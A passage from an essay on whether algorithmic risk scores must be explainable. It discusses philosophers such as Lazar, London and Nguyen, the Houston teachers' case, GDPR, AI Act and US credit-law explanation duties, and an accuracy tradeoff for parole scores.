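Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that institutions owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, not just to the person they score. Power over others threatens freedom and equality even when used well, so citizens must be able to tell whether those who hold it are following the rules and have the right to use it.

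Suppose a town picks 1,000 litter wardens at random, notifies only the wardens, and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. You can't know whether this person is an official, and Lazar argues that the town has therefore failed to give the wardens any authority.

For a risk score, this standard calls for a long file. The public needs to know:

- which rules the score applies, and whether the institution is entitled to apply them
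- what data the developers used, and whether it's proper evidence for this decision
- whether the score treats similar people alike
- whether a small change in the data, or an equally good model, would have reversed the decision
- who made the design choices, and who authorised them to do so

A points table would supply only part of this, and an institution could document much of it for a deep network. Lazar thinks explanations of this sort are already technically possible, but also wants developers to use, where they can, models that show how much each feature contributed. A community that relies on models even scientists can't understand is less self-governing, much as a person who lives by horoscopes is, even if that person happens to do well.

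Lazar requires more than a good justification for each decision. If a parole board rolled dice to decide whether to release a prisoner, the public would have a complaint about how the board used its power, even if the board could prove that the release was right.

The explanation has to make sense to a reasonably competent citizen, but institutions needn't prepare one for every decision. Where openness would let people game a score, institutions can explain it to the public's representatives instead. Lazar extends much of this duty to explain to private companies that govern on the public's behalf, such as platforms that enforce copyright law, so being private would hardly exempt X.

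### Proven accuracy instead of reasons

Lazar answers an objection from the philosopher Alex John London, who argues that in medicine proven accuracy often matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Some treatments with convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, on the plausible theory that this would stop cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. A general preference for readable models could likewise lead to deaths if those models miss more cases of a disease.

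London also reads the asthma example differently from Rudin. In London's view, the model's prediction was right but unsuited to deciding who needed care. London would therefore approve each model only for the decision researchers have tested it on.

Lazar replies that medicine is a special case. Trials can measure accuracy, patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to get better. Often none of this is true of a parole score, which nobody can fully test and which a board may use against a prisoner's interests. The British citizens' juries made a similar distinction between medicine and criminal justice.

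In *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri (2021) summarises a paper by Maya Krishnan, who objects to treating interpretability as an end in itself. Krishnan argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people mostly want interpretability as a means to something else, such as preventing discrimination. They can often pursue that goal directly. For example, a lender can check whether it wrongly refuses more women than men by comparing outcomes, whatever model it uses.

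Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019), in *Transparency As Design Publicity*, think post-hoc explanations can mislead the public. They want institutions to justify an opaque system by publishing what it is for and how well it does that job. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that anyone can extract the explanations people want from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

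Outcomes are the right measure of whether a score works well for thousands of people, but they are much less help to one person with a wrong answer on file, like Glenn Rodríguez, or to a critic who thinks a weight is too high.

### Should machines have to explain more than people do?

People can't fully explain their own decisions either. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant without realising it, and sincerely give some other reason. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, conclude that critics often hold machines to an unrealistic standard. They support a right to explanation, but only to the sort of explanation that people give each other. This is usually a few sentences about the factor that mattered most, with no account of the neurons involved. By this standard, a bank using a deep network wouldn't have to disclose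 the network's weights. It could tell an applicant that recent missed payments had counted most against them, if that was true.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard of transparency for machines than for people. They discuss a Boeing 737 Max crash that killed 189 people. In everyday terms, the plane's control software "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to push the nose down. This explanation leaves out the most important fact, that the design relied heavily on one sensor, which had failed. Investigators needed the technical details to find this out. People are also more responsible for what an algorithm does than for what a loan officer does, because they choose how to build the algorithm but can't rewire the officer's brain.

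Günther and Kasirzadeh treat the higher standard as a default that other considerations can override, for instance when applying it would rule out a very useful but opaque system. Their example is a good argument for giving investigators full access, but it doesn't show that the passengers should have been able to read the software.

The reasons people give also affect their later decisions. A judge who tells one defendant that they got bail because of their clean record will find it awkward to refuse bail to the next defendant with a clean record. But when a second method is used to explain a deep network's score, the explanation has no effect on how the network scores the next person.

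### Reasons that only experts can see

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks this pressure to act on publicly defensible reasons can do harm. *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) starts from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's complaint that demands for transparency make people hide their real reasons and invent others for the public. Nguyen argues that the result can be worse if experts are honest. Many of their reasons make sense only to people with the same training, so experts who have to justify everything to outsiders may stop acting on those reasons and do only what is easy to defend. Nguyen accepts that transparency also exposes bias and corruption, and sees no easy way to get the benefits without the harm.

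For example, an experienced editor may trust a small newspaper because its reporters are careful with their sources and know when a story isn't ready. The invented formula for news sources doesn't include these qualities. If a platform tells its editors to justify every rating by the formula, they can't give credit for the reporters' good judgement, only for things the formula includes, such as a corrections policy.

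In *Value Capture* (2024), Nguyen describes how simple numbers can also replace the values they were meant to serve. Someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring mainly about steps. A newspaper could set out to inform its readers, adopt a published score as a convenient measure, and eventually judge its work by that score. This differs from gaming, because a newspaper that pads its articles with tide times still knows that it isn't informing anyone, while one whose values have changed may think it is doing well.

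In a related 2026 paper in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz conclude that Vredenburgh's argument can't support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may still require detailed explanations in particular cases. They argue that people can use an explanation to defend themselves only if it is true and someone can check it, and that demanding such explanations makes open-ended decisions worse. In these decisions, part of the task is working out what counts as a good answer. A committee choosing a museum director, for example, may not know what it is looking for until it meets the candidates. Credit and bail are less open-ended, because institutions decide beforehand that they want to predict repayment or missed court dates.

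The best reply to Nguyen is that replacing a points table with a deep network doesn't restore the expert's judgement. A network that rates newspapers learns from recorded results, such as fact-checkers' verdicts, and still produces a number that newspapers can become obsessed with. It may detect patterns that no formula includes, but colleagues can't ask it about a rating and argue with the answer, as they can with an editor. Nguyen's argument therefore supports leaving room for human judgement more than it supports opaque scores. A platform could publish a simple score, let its editors depart from it, and have outside editors review their reasons. Reviewers with the right training could assess reasons that the public can't. The public would still have to trust them, so this is a compromise of the kind Nguyen expects, not a complete answer. It would be better than Louisiana's approach to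 TIGER, which stops parole board members from questioning the score.

### The Houston teachers' case

Houston's school district used secret scores to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The company SAS calculated them with a statistical model, not a deep network, to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. An expert working for the teachers couldn't reproduce the scores. In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, allowed the teachers to take their claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct before losing their jobs.

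The ruling concerned whether the scores could be checked, not whether the model was simple. Smith rejected the teachers' argument that using the scores at all was irrational, since American constitutional law gives public bodies a lot of freedom to use crude tools. SAS could keep its trade secrets, but if that secrecy prevented a fair process, the remedy would be to stop the district from dismissing people based on the scores.

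Publishing the formula would have solved only part of the problem. The district had told teachers that it couldn't correct one person's score without rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's. To verify a single score, a teacher would have needed the data behind all of them. The same is true of a fact-check's score in Community Notes. The case never went to trial. In October 2017 the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

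### What the laws on explanations require

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. In the Austrian phone case, the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a bare formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result.

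A company can do this for a deep network by changing the data and running the network again. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* argues that the European right is workable only with interpretable models, because post-hoc explanations are too unreliable for contesting a decision. That is a fair criticism of methods such as LIME, but not of a rerun. However, the customer still can't tell from a rerun whether the rule is reasonable.

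The Court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A prisoner in Rodríguez's position would have gained more from such a rule than from a simpler model.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation even when a decision isn't fully automated. It covers high-risk uses such as credit scoring, hiring, education, welfare and policing. If a decision based on such a system seriously affects someone, and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right could apply to a caseworker's decision based on a score, but it doesn't cover ratings of news sites.

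The Act's provisions were generally due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on these high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules but relies on them to define which systems are high-risk, so a delay would make it unclear when people can first use the right it grants.

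Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender that refuses an applicant must be ready to give the principal reasons. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. But the official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying how that counted against the applicant, who may then have a true reason and still not know what to change.

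In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules, said that lenders couldn't use a complex algorithm as an excuse for failing to give specific reasons. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but that didn't remove the duty, which comes from the statute and the regulation. The Bureau's November 2025 proposal to narrow the regulation concerned discrimination, not the reasons lenders must give.

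None of these laws requires a simple model, but they make an opaque one risky for a company that can't find out why it refused someone.

### Two more correct decisions in every hundred

Suppose a readable score is correct for 70 people in every 100 and an opaque one is correct for 72, but nobody affected by the opaque score can follow it or any explanation of it. For every 1,000 people, the opaque score makes 280 mistakes and the readable one makes 300.

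If the score detects strokes on brain scans, most of these philosophers could accept the opaque model. London would want a trial to confirm the improvement. Lazar's conditions for tolerating opacity would usually hold. Vredenburgh's concern about planning hardly applies, since patients don't plan their lives around how a stroke test will score them.

If the score decides who gets parole, the opaque model is much harder to defend. Vredenburgh would rule it out, because prisoners couldn't learn what they had to do to qualify. Binns would probably say that the board had failed to justify its decisions. Lazar could accept the score only if the public, perhaps through its representatives, could still establish that the board was using its power properly. Even Zerilli and colleagues could object, because a prisoner couldn't follow a short statement of the main reason. London's argument is also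 weak here, because the figure of 72 is partly a guess about prisoners who were never released.

The board might also be able to use the opaque model without leaving the decision to it. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) argues that opaque systems can support even high-risk decisions, as long as people do more than check the output. For instance, the board could use the opaque score to choose files for a second look. Board members would then have to find their own reasons for changing a decision, and could give those reasons to the prisoner.

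Appeals could also close the gap. The readable score makes 300 mistakes, so it would catch up if appeals corrected 20 more mistakes, or one in 15, than they corrected for the opaque score, without introducing new ones. Mistyped answers and facts missing from the file might account for that many, but nobody has measured this, and people in the apartment experiment often failed to notice a bad estimate with the formula in front of them. Before a parole board gives up a score that prisoners can follow, it should compare the two scores on the decisions that stand after appeals, because the opaque score may no longer have its two-point advantage.
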